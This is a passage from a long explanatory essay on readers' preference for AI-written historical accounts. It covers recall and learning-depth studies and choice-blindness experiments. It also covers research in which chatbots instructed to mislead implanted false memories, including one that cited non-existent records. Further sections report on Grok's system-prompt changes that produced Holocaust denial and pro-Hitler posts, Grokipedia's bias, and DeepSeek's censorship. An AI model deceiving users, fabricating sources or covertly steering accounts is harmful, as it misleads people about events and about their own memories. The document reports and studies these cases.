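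### The documents that nobody read

The experiments did not include any primary documents, though many survive from that week in Seattle. Two days before the strike began, Anna Louise Strong told workers in an editorial in the *Seattle Union Record*, the unions' newspaper, that they were starting on a road that led no one knew where. The mayor, Ole Hanson, later described the strike as an attempted revolution.

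Either text might well move readers by more than a tenth of a point, since both writers were trying to persuade people. Original documents can be slanted too, but readers can usually tell who is speaking and what the speaker wants. Someone who reads Hanson knows he opposed the strikers, and can go on to read Strong. GPT-4o's summary would combine the two accounts in one calm tone, and the reader would have no way of knowing how much came from each.

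The experiments didn't include original documents, so they can't show what people lose or gain by reading an AI account instead. The participants also didn't choose their texts, so the results don't show which they would have preferred. The results do provide a reason someone could give for preferring an AI account, which is that she remembers more of it.

### Working through links

The recall advantage seems to conflict with seven studies reported in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025). In these studies, which had 10,462 participants in total, people who learned from AI answers gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search.

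Shiri Melumad, a professor of marketing, describes the usual procedure in her studies with Jin Ho Yun in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, an article reprinted by PsyPost. They asked people to learn about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and randomly assigned them to use either an AI system such as ChatGPT or the links from a Google search. The participants then wrote advice on the subject for a friend and reported how much they had learned, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Those who had used the AI wrote less informative advice.

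To check whether the two groups had learned different amounts because they found different information, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts in some experiments, either as a single AI answer or spread over web pages. The AI group's knowledge was still shallower. Adding live web links to the AI answer didn't close the gap, which fits with how rarely people in Pew's study clicked the sources in an Overview.

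A person's report of how much she has learned is weak evidence, since people who have worked harder may just feel that they know more. So the researchers also asked others to judge the advice. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know how the writers had learned about the subject, found the AI group's advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Their judgments are much better evidence, though an evaluator can find advice about gardening informative without knowing whether it is right.

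There are other reasons for caution. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants received the same pay whatever the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake might behave differently. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers did become more careful when they were paid for accuracy. The topics were also practical, and Melumad and Yun's conclusion concerns procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. It may not apply to reading about a strike, since few people do so to learn how to hold one.

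No independent replication of the seven experiments is known. In an earlier study of this kind, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that students who researched a scientific question with a language model used less mental effort and went into less depth than students who used a search engine.

Other results are harder to reconcile. *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, a small study of medical teaching, found that students who used ChatGPT or Google wrote more detailed answers than students who had a paper or a video. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. But *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged and then did worse on a test than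 a control group.

### Why recall and depth can part ways

Karell and colleagues compared two finished texts. Neither the Wikipedia group nor the AI group searched, chose between pages or compared sources, so the clearer text had the advantage. Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with piecing together an understanding from several. Both results can be true, because a good summary may be easier to remember than a worse one and still teach readers less than working through several sources themselves.

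The two teams also tested different things. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "The strike lasted from 6 to 11 February." A reader who sees a multiple-choice question on the dates a minute later only has to recognise the answer, and a short, plain sentence helps her do that. If a friend asks her why the strike ended when it did, then to answer well she has to connect several facts, decide which of them mattered and notice where her sources disagree. Someone who has read three web pages has already started doing this, because the pages overlap, contradict each other and leave things out, whereas someone who has read a single summary was given the connections and had no reason to form her own.

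Yun, who teaches at New Mexico State University, puts the point in terms of convenience. He told the university's newsroom that search engines make people ask questions, compare sources and combine them, whereas AI systems "pre-package" the information.

If that explanation is right, original documents should resemble web links more than Wikipedia. Strong's editorial and Hanson's statement come without a synthesis, so readers have to work out for themselves how two people could describe one strike so differently. The benefit might be even larger than with links, since most web pages are already summaries. But documents are also much harder to read, and a participant who gives up halfway through a page of union minutes learns less than one who reads six clear paragraphs. Nobody has tested whether readers more often work through the documents or give up.

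How people use the AI also matters. Karell and colleagues cite research in schools in which students learned more in the long term from AI tutors that gave hints than from models that gave the answer at once. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an approach in which students use AI to clarify a problem and find keywords, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check sources. A chatbot that explained the background and then asked readers what they thought of Strong's editorial might give them both good recall and some depth of understanding.

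### Good reasons to prefer an AI account

A reader may know exactly what original documents offer and still have good reasons to choose an AI account, so a preference for the account isn't necessarily due to laziness or someone's influence.

Original documents assume background knowledge. Strong was writing for people who knew that the strike had begun as a dispute over shipyard pay. A reader who doesn't know this will misunderstand her, and an account can explain it in two sentences. Specialist writing poses the same problem. In an experiment described in ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, people understood scientific papers better from GPT-4's simple summaries than from the researchers' own summaries, and described the content more accurately and in more detail. Those researchers had taken part in the events they described, so the experiment comes a little closer than a comparison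 with Wikipedia does to testing an AI account against an original, although a scientist's summary for the public is much easier to read than a court file.

Documents are also one-sided, sometimes very much so. Someone with time for only one text about Seattle would be better off with a fair summary than with Hanson's statement, which could leave her believing that the city had narrowly escaped a revolution. Nobody has time to read the documents on everything. A person who asks twenty questions about the past in a month can look into at most one of them properly, and she can reasonably rely on accounts for the rest.

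These reasons for preferring accounts apply equally to textbooks and encyclopedias, which people read long before AI. A chatbot can also write an account of almost any event, at whatever length and level the reader wants, and answer her next question. The gain in recall, if it holds up for other events and newer models, would be another reason to prefer AI accounts. It would be a respectable reason, since a reader could learn about the experiment and endorse her preference based on the result.

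These reasons hold if she wants to know what happened in Seattle and when, but not if she wants to know how it felt to join a strike without knowing how it would end, or to judge for herself whether Hanson believed what he said. They also assume that the account is fair, which she can't tell from how much she has learned. If she chose among the four versions only by how many facts readers remembered, she would choose the conservative one, whatever her own politics.

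## Experiments in which people accepted a false account of their own choice or memory

Readers of the Seattle summaries could not see how the wording moved their opinions. If they had chosen a text themselves, they would presumably have been surer of what they had chosen. But psychologists have tested that kind of certainty since 2005 and found that people often accept a false report of their own choice, and even give reasons for a choice they did not make. If this can happen with a preference for AI accounts, asking people what they prefer and why is a poor way to find out whether the preference is their own.

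### A card trick with photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

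Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting every form of detection, including what people said in an interview afterwards, raised the figure to 26 per cent at most. People with unlimited time to look did slightly better, but even when the two faces were quite different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of the switches at the time.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and certain as the explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance praising a smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn. These participants had evidently retained something of their first choice, but they didn't object to the photograph. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to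 notice the switch "choice blindness".

They also mention a more radical possibility, that people may make up their reasons for real choices in much the same way. The experiment can't establish that, but it does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a preference. If Marta, the invented reader in Graz, can say exactly why she prefers her assistant to old documents, she may be remembering her reasons or making them up as she speaks, and a listener would find it hard to tell which.

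### Altered answers about morals and politics

Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, but Johansson's group at Lund University in Sweden later tested opinions too. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) handed out a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies that was rigged to reverse two of each person's answers. When participants discussed their answers afterwards, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few moments earlier.

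*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment conducted during a Swedish general election. The researchers asked people how they meant to vote, then surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They secretly changed some answers to those of the opposing camp and asked people to explain them. They then added up the altered answers into a political score and asked again how people meant to vote. Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changed answers, and some shifted their voting intentions.

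Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar test in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident about switched answers, including when they hadn't noticed the switch. Accepting a false answer on a form evidently doesn't always lead people to act on it.

Whether the changed opinion lasts matters here, because a brief preference for AI accounts would probably do little to draw people away from original documents. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. One group only had to confirm its answers, while another also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same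 issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, especially among those who had argued for them. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

*Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback made Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, "at least momentarily". It suggests that people infer what they think from their own survey answers, much as an outsider would. People could make the same kind of inference from a list of their past requests to a chatbot.

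### Swapped AI answers

The test closest to AI accounts is a small study in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a preprint by a researcher at Cambridge Judge Business School. In it, 50 people online compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice, and asked them to justify it.

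Participants did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page replaced it with one in which Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised the replacement as "specific and accurate".

The 91 per cent figure overstates how completely people were fooled. Wu used language models to code the replies, and they counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not her choice. A complaint that the answer was poor didn't count. About 40 per cent of participants showed awareness of the swaps at some point, and nine described the manipulation in the final questionnaire after objecting to none of their four swaps. The participants' choices also matched the earlier ratings of the same answers only 56.1 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Many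 of them may have had no real preference between two mediocre paragraphs for the swap to overturn.

### A robbery and a tattoo

A chatbot can also give people a false account of what they have witnessed. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, a quarter of them answered 25 questions in a written survey, a quarter got the questions from a scripted chatbot, a quarter got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, and the rest got no questions at this stage. Five of the questions contained something false. One asked about a camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

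The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details, and it often embellished them. For example, it told one participant that the non-existent car was probably on film. Everyone then answered questions about what they had seen, and nearly all did so again a week later.

| Group (50 people each) | False memories out of five, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
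| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the day of the experiment, the GPT-4 group had more than three times as many false memories as the group with no questions. A week later it had less than twice as many, because false memories had increased in the other group. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had begun to confuse the video with later suggestions or their own imagination. The follow-up questions may have contributed, since they also mentioned the false details. The GPT-4 group was still more confident in its mistakes, at 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.68 for the group with no questions.

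The scripted chatbot is the best comparison for measuring the effect of the GPT-4 chatbot's replies, because it asked the same questions but gave no feedback. The difference of about half a false memory is less certain than it looks, because Chan and colleagues describe a strict statistical correction in their methods but report their results with a more lenient one. A rough calculation suggests that, under the strict correction, the difference between the two chatbots would fall well short of statistical significance, while the difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the written survey would remain barely significant.

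One conversation is directly relevant to historical documents. A participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", and added that few people had observed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one.

This may not have been a false memory in the strict sense. Someone who thinks a police chatbot is telling her that the records show a tattoo has a reason to believe there was one, and may answer from that belief rather than from a mental image. But the result is still troubling, because the chatbot cited a primary document that didn't exist to someone who had no way to ask for it.

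### Misremembering an article

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then divided them into five groups of 36. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. One group only read the article. Another also read an honest summary by GPT-4o, and a third read a misleading one. The last two groups discussed the article with the model, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other. Everyone then had to recall whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

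People who had talked with the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points about what they had read and remembered the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. In their abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this effect as an increase in false memories, but Hedrih reports that the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The participants had read the original only minutes before, and an AI account still altered their memory of it. Someone who reads only the AI account has no memory of the original to compare it with. In contrast to the robbery study, people who had talked with the misleading chatbot were the least sure of what they recalled, possibly because it contradicted what they had read, whereas the police chatbot mostly praised people's answers. Readers who are unsure have some reason to go back to the original, but the experiment tested only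 immediate recall, not whether people would do so.

Photographs can be original documents too. An overview by MIT Media Lab, where the group works, describes an experiment in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from edited images had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the unedited images again.

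### "As you always prefer"

Suppose Marta asked for original documents in about half of her questions last spring. In the autumn, her assistant begins its answers with "Here is a summary, as you always prefer". She doesn't remember always preferring summaries, but she has no clear memory of what she did prefer, so she accepts the remark and later repeats it to her grandson. The argument that this could happen has several steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

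1. People often accept a false report of a choice they have just made. Researchers have shown this repeatedly, with faces, opinions and AI answers.
2. Some people then move towards the choice they never made. The Lund experiments found such shifts in opinion up to a week later, while the Argentine experiment found none in voting intentions.
3. A chatbot can deliver the false report. Chan and colleagues tested this for events that people had seen, and Wu tested a web page that misreported choices. No known experiment has used a chatbot that misreports its user's own past requests.
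4. The false report works for a habit as well as for a single choice. This is conjecture. Marta will have forgotten most of her individual requests, which makes her easier to mislead, but she also has a general idea of what kind of reader she is.
5. A person who accepts the report goes on to open fewer documents. This is also conjecture.

Commercial assistants already store information about their users between conversations. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examines the privacy risks of that memory. A company could also use it to give people a false history of their own tastes, though there is no known case of this. Pataranutaporn describes a similar trick with news in Bloomberg's *AI Doesn't Just Lie, It Can Make You Believe It* (2025). He points out that a deceiver who can persuade people that they once read something on a newspaper's website doesn't need to fake the site, because "People don't usually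 question their own memory".

The false report would not have to be deliberate, either. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares AI-written accounts of a person's days with records of that person's life. When two models released in 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote accounts without those records, the accounts failed the check on all 60 days sampled. If Marta asks an assistant what she usually wants, and it has no access to her earlier requests, it could invent her tastes just as easily.

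The most likely version may involve no false statement. An assistant could truthfully tell Marta that she has read 300 summaries and opened two documents. If the small grey icon caused that pattern, the report would describe her clicks accurately but mislead her about her taste. She might then conclude that she isn't someone who reads documents, much as the Swedish and American participants drew conclusions from their altered surveys. Checking her record for accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, though she might well reject her conclusion if she learned about the icon.

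People can also disown a choice they did make. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. So although showing Marta a correct log of her requests from last spring would help, she might not recognise the requests as her own.

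### Silence, weak preferences and replication

The most serious objection to the choice experiments is that participants counted as "blind" may often have noticed the wrong photograph and played along, perhaps because they suspected a mix-up or didn't want to embarrass the experimenter. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils and found signs that some detected swaps they didn't report. The lower confidence in Argentina and the nine participants who told Wu about the swaps only at the end fit this explanation.

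Wu thinks the distinction doesn't matter for companies that collect such ratings, because they see only the recorded choice. It matters a good deal for Marta, because if she notices that the assistant is wrong about her and can't be bothered to argue, her stated preference may have changed but her actual preference hasn't. Failing to object to a noticed error doesn't easily explain the shifts that Strandberg and colleagues measured a week later, unless people were trying to stay consistent with what they had already said.

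The researchers also deceived people on purpose, using practised tricks in a setting where participants had no reason to expect them. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic with food and drink, notes that the face experiment works better with a live experimenter than on a screen. That would make a chatbot less likely to succeed, though the low detection rate in Wu's online study suggests that a screen can be enough. Participants' trust in the experimenter is harder to dismiss as artificial, because people who use an AI assistant every day trust it too.

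Caring about a choice may do little to help people notice that it has been switched. Detection does tend to be higher for opinions than for faces, and Wu puts it at between a third and a half of switches for moral attitudes. But in the 2013 election study it was only 22 per cent, on issues that divided the country. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice more personal gave those age groups no protection, and political involvement made no clear difference in Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment. Most people probably also care less about how they read history than about how they vote. A historian, or someone researching her grandmother's life, would be much harder to persuade that she had always wanted the summary.

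The basic effect has replicated well outside Lund. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer choices, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, and argues that forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect. There is less evidence that a false report changes later behaviour, and it is less consistent. The three false-memory experiments with AI all come from one group at MIT, used between 36 and 50 people per condition, and have no known independent replication. Their chatbots ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and were instructed to mislead, so the experiments can't show how often a current assistant with ordinary instructions would lead someone to misremember what she had seen or read.

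## Grok, Grokipedia and DeepSeek: companies and governments that steer the account

The MIT researchers had to instruct their chatbots to mislead people, and any company that runs a chatbot can do the same. The company also chooses the training data, the sources the chatbot searches and the answers it blocks, and a government can dictate some of these choices by law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are two of the most closely studied examples.

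### A plan to rewrite and retrain

On 21 June 2025 Musk wrote on X, the social network xAI had acquired that March, that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then "retrain on that". LatestLY's *Grok 3.5 Will Add Missing Information* reproduces the post, in which he also complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, he had earlier accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

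For history, training a model on rewritten accounts matters more than the rewriting itself. If Grok writes a new account of the Seattle strike, readers can compare it with the old ones. But readers can't tell from a later model's answers what xAI took out if that model was trained on the new account instead of the old ones.

"Errors" can also mean different things. Correcting the date of a treaty is harmless, but historians mostly disagree about causes and emphasis, and whoever deletes "errors" of that kind settles the argument. Adding "missing information" is riskier still. A historian can guess what a lost letter said and label the guess, but Gemini Pro invented a wartime diary for Setsuko S. without labelling it as invented. xAI has not disclosed how far it has gone with the retraining.

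### Grok and the Holocaust

By then, changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every user's question, had altered Grok's answers twice. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI acknowledged the change and called it unauthorised.

In May, Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in answer to unrelated questions. When asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, it cast doubt on the figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI attributed both to another unauthorised change and promised to publish the system prompt. Grok soon gave the figure of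 six million again.

The Independent printed what appears to be part of the May instruction, which told Grok to "highlight the need for more primary data" while "remaining skeptical of mainstream narratives". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that somebody had meant this for questions about South Africa but got the opening words wrong, so it applied to every question. If the wording is genuine, whoever wrote it used a call for original evidence to spread doubt. This is a problem for anyone who wants readers to go back to the documents, because the demand sounds scholarly even when it is used this way. Grok could have cited the many original documents on the Holocaust, including the Nazi state's own deportation records.

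The worst episode came on 8 July, four days after Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", when Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News quotes a reply that named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and describes Grok's May answer as Holocaust denial.

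xAI apologised. In the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, so the company blamed the instructions rather than the model. Musk's explanations were different. On 9 July he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces, he complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

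These explanations can all be true. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers first train language models on unfiltered online text, and that the models don't precisely understand their instructions. On that view, Grok was trained on extremist writing, and the July instructions made it much more likely to reproduce it. If xAI's account is right, nobody at the company wanted this. The episode is still good evidence that a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's version of the Nazi period overnight for everyone who uses it.

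In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". The post was still up two days later, with a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. In later posts Grok said the first one was wrong and pointed to evidence that the gas chambers had killed more than a million people.

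Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025 over complaints about biased algorithms, and they now added denial of crimes against humanity to the case, which also came to include sexual deepfakes and data offences. Musk had already called the investigation "politically motivated", according to Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026), and he did not attend an interview in April 2026. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over in May and that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation. The case is still at an early stage, well short of a trial.

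### An encyclopedia made from Wikipedia

In September 2025 the investor David Sacks, an ally of Trump, posted that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased" and that "an army of left-wing activists" maintained its biographies. He thought the problem was growing because AI models train on Wikipedia. Musk replied with the first announcement of Grokipedia, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025), and xAI launched it on 27 October with about 885,000 articles. Readers can suggest changes but can't edit articles themselves. Espinosa Wang (2026) notes that xAI has published nothing about how it reviews the suggestions, in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*.

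Within days of the launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's articles and compared them with Wikipedia's. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56 per cent carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. They measured similarity with embeddings, the method the Luxembourg library uses to match questions with newspaper articles. The articles with a notice scored 0.90 on average, and the rest scored 0.77. Some of the articles without a notice were copies too. One, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's slip "Commissioned on 1996".

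In a random sample of 30,000 Grokipedia articles, most on technology and sport had the notice, but most on history, warfare, politics and biography did not. History is therefore among the subjects Grok rewrote most. The articles also cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but the mix of sources was worse by two standards.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
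| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to websites rated 0.6 or higher out of 1 by outside experts | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Most of the table's figures are based on Wikipedia's own rules, so Wikipedia was almost bound to score better than Grokipedia. (Triedman did this study independently, but he also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to Wikipedia's parent foundation.) The outside ratings are a fairer standard, and they also favor Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin. Neither standard covers most of the citations. Still, Grokipedia's launch version cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never cited it.

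In Grokipedia's favor, nineteen of the hundred websites it cites most are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's top hundred. Wikipedia relies more on news. It also prohibits original research and prefers secondary accounts, so its articles do not lead readers especially directly to primary documents either.

Some of Grokipedia's citations link to conversations that people had with the chatbot Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 of these links. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites a conversation that began with a request to "dig up some dirt" on him, and a claim from Grok's answer appeared near the top of the article. A reader who follows that footnote expecting a document will find another AI account, written at a user's request.

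In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalist Bill Adair (2026) checked what two Grokipedia articles said about him. One credited him with another Bill Adair's career in minor league baseball. The other, which was about him and was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", had 32 errors in 5,600 words, only seven of which were inventions. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked any criticism of his work. He concludes that AI is quite good at finding obscure details and that Wikipedia's editors could use it for that.

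### Whether Wikipedia leans too

Some evidence supports Musk and Sacks. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites earlier research which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to be somewhat more negative in tone about public figures on the right than those on the left. Other researchers blame the narrow range of its editors, who are mostly young, white, Western and male.

Vlahos and colleagues had four language models rate Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's articles as biased, and Wikipedia was more favourable to socially liberal politicians, which gives the complaint about Wikipedia some support. But they rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, and Grokipedia particularly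 favoured politicians on the economic right. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference in Grok's ratings was very small.

The comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the models used as judges differed widely in what they rated as biased. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 per cent of all the articles neutral, and Anthropic's Claude only 25 per cent. Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which could have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same.

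*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. The study used a classifier, a model that estimates from each sentence whether its writer supports conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a bill in April 2019 that banned abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia gives the same fact but begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Neither sentence is false, but the classifier assigned a probability close to 1 that a conservative wrote Grokipedia's version.

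On that measure, 89 per cent of Republican biographies were further to the right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia in February 2026, compared with 53 per cent of Democratic ones. Koch and Posztos then matched the articles about members of Congress to a score *x* for how each member had voted, from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. By November, Grokipedia's articles were on average roughly 0.067 + 0.227*x* further right than Wikipedia's, with negative values meaning further left. For a conservative with a score of 0.5, the article would be 0.18 further right, and for a liberal with a score of −0.5, it would be 0.05 further left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party.

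The formula is better evidence that Grokipedia stretches the scores apart than that it treats both sides evenly. A politician exactly in the middle, with a score of 0, still moves 0.067 to the right, about half the average Republican's shift. Grokipedia seems to write about politicians more as their own supporters would, and also to move the whole range somewhat to the right. However, the classifier can't distinguish a biased sentence from one that merely describes a politician's views, and nobody has tested whether other language models would write the same kind of biography.

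Koch and Posztos also looked for signs that Musk's personal interests had influenced the articles. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent heavily with 31 in similar races where it had not, and found no clear difference in slant. The groups are small, but a large effect should have appeared if Musk had ordered flattering articles about the candidates he backed.

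### Five months without an edit

Open editing seems to reduce bias on Wikipedia, as Koch and Posztos cite research in which the most frequently revised articles were less biased. Grokipedia has a public log of suggested edits, but in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) checked 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision dated after late April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the articles had changed. Even the page on Musk's company SpaceX did not mention its stock market launch in June.

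The log also contained errors. A mass rewrite in March had apparently altered the passages that older suggestions referred to, and the system then relabelled accepted edits as rejected, sometimes when the article still contained the change. A historian using the log to trace how an article developed would have got a false account.

Mistakes in such an encyclopedia can be hard to remove. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes how Grokipedia's first article about her falsely claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. During the freeze, nobody in her position could have had such a mistake corrected. Updates resumed in late September 2026, but Adair still found the encyclopedia often out of date in November.

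Other chatbots use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson report a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers by AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. Grokipedia's share is small, but through these answers xAI's choices reach people who have never opened Grokipedia.

### What DeepSeek will not discuss

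China's government sets conditions for offering chatbots to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state or that harms the country's image. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, a model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set has to include questions about Chinese history, so a company can't comply by having its chatbot avoid the past altogether.

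Neither text mentions the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Companies have to work out for themselves which subjects are dangerous, and decades of censorship in other media leave little doubt that the killings are one of them.

Researchers have found two ways DeepSeek complies. The first is a filter on the running service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used DeepSeek's paid developer API to ask the DeepSeek-R1 model, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics. Sometimes the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

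A filter like that disappears when people download a model and run it on their own computers, as DeepSeek allows, but some refusals remain. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examines a smaller version of R1, which normally reasons step by step before it answers. The paper describes how this reasoning often stops as soon as it has begun and is followed by an apology. DeepSeek had made this version by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's output, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training examples rather than from the web text that Meta had used.

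*R1dacted* (2025) supports that explanation. Its researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and gave the same prompts to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of them. Both models came from one company under one set of laws, so the law alone can't account for the difference, and something in R1's later training probably does. The rarest kind of censorship in V3 was a refusal that appeared just 48 times, mostly in answer to prompts about the Tiananmen massacre. (The 13.4 per cent is not a rate for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the prompts for being ones that R1 censors.)

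No known study has measured how much each cause contributes to the silence. Raw training text may also play a part, since Chinese websites contain little about 1989. The tests date from early 2025, before DeepSeek released its V4 models, and the figures provide little evidence about other Chinese companies.

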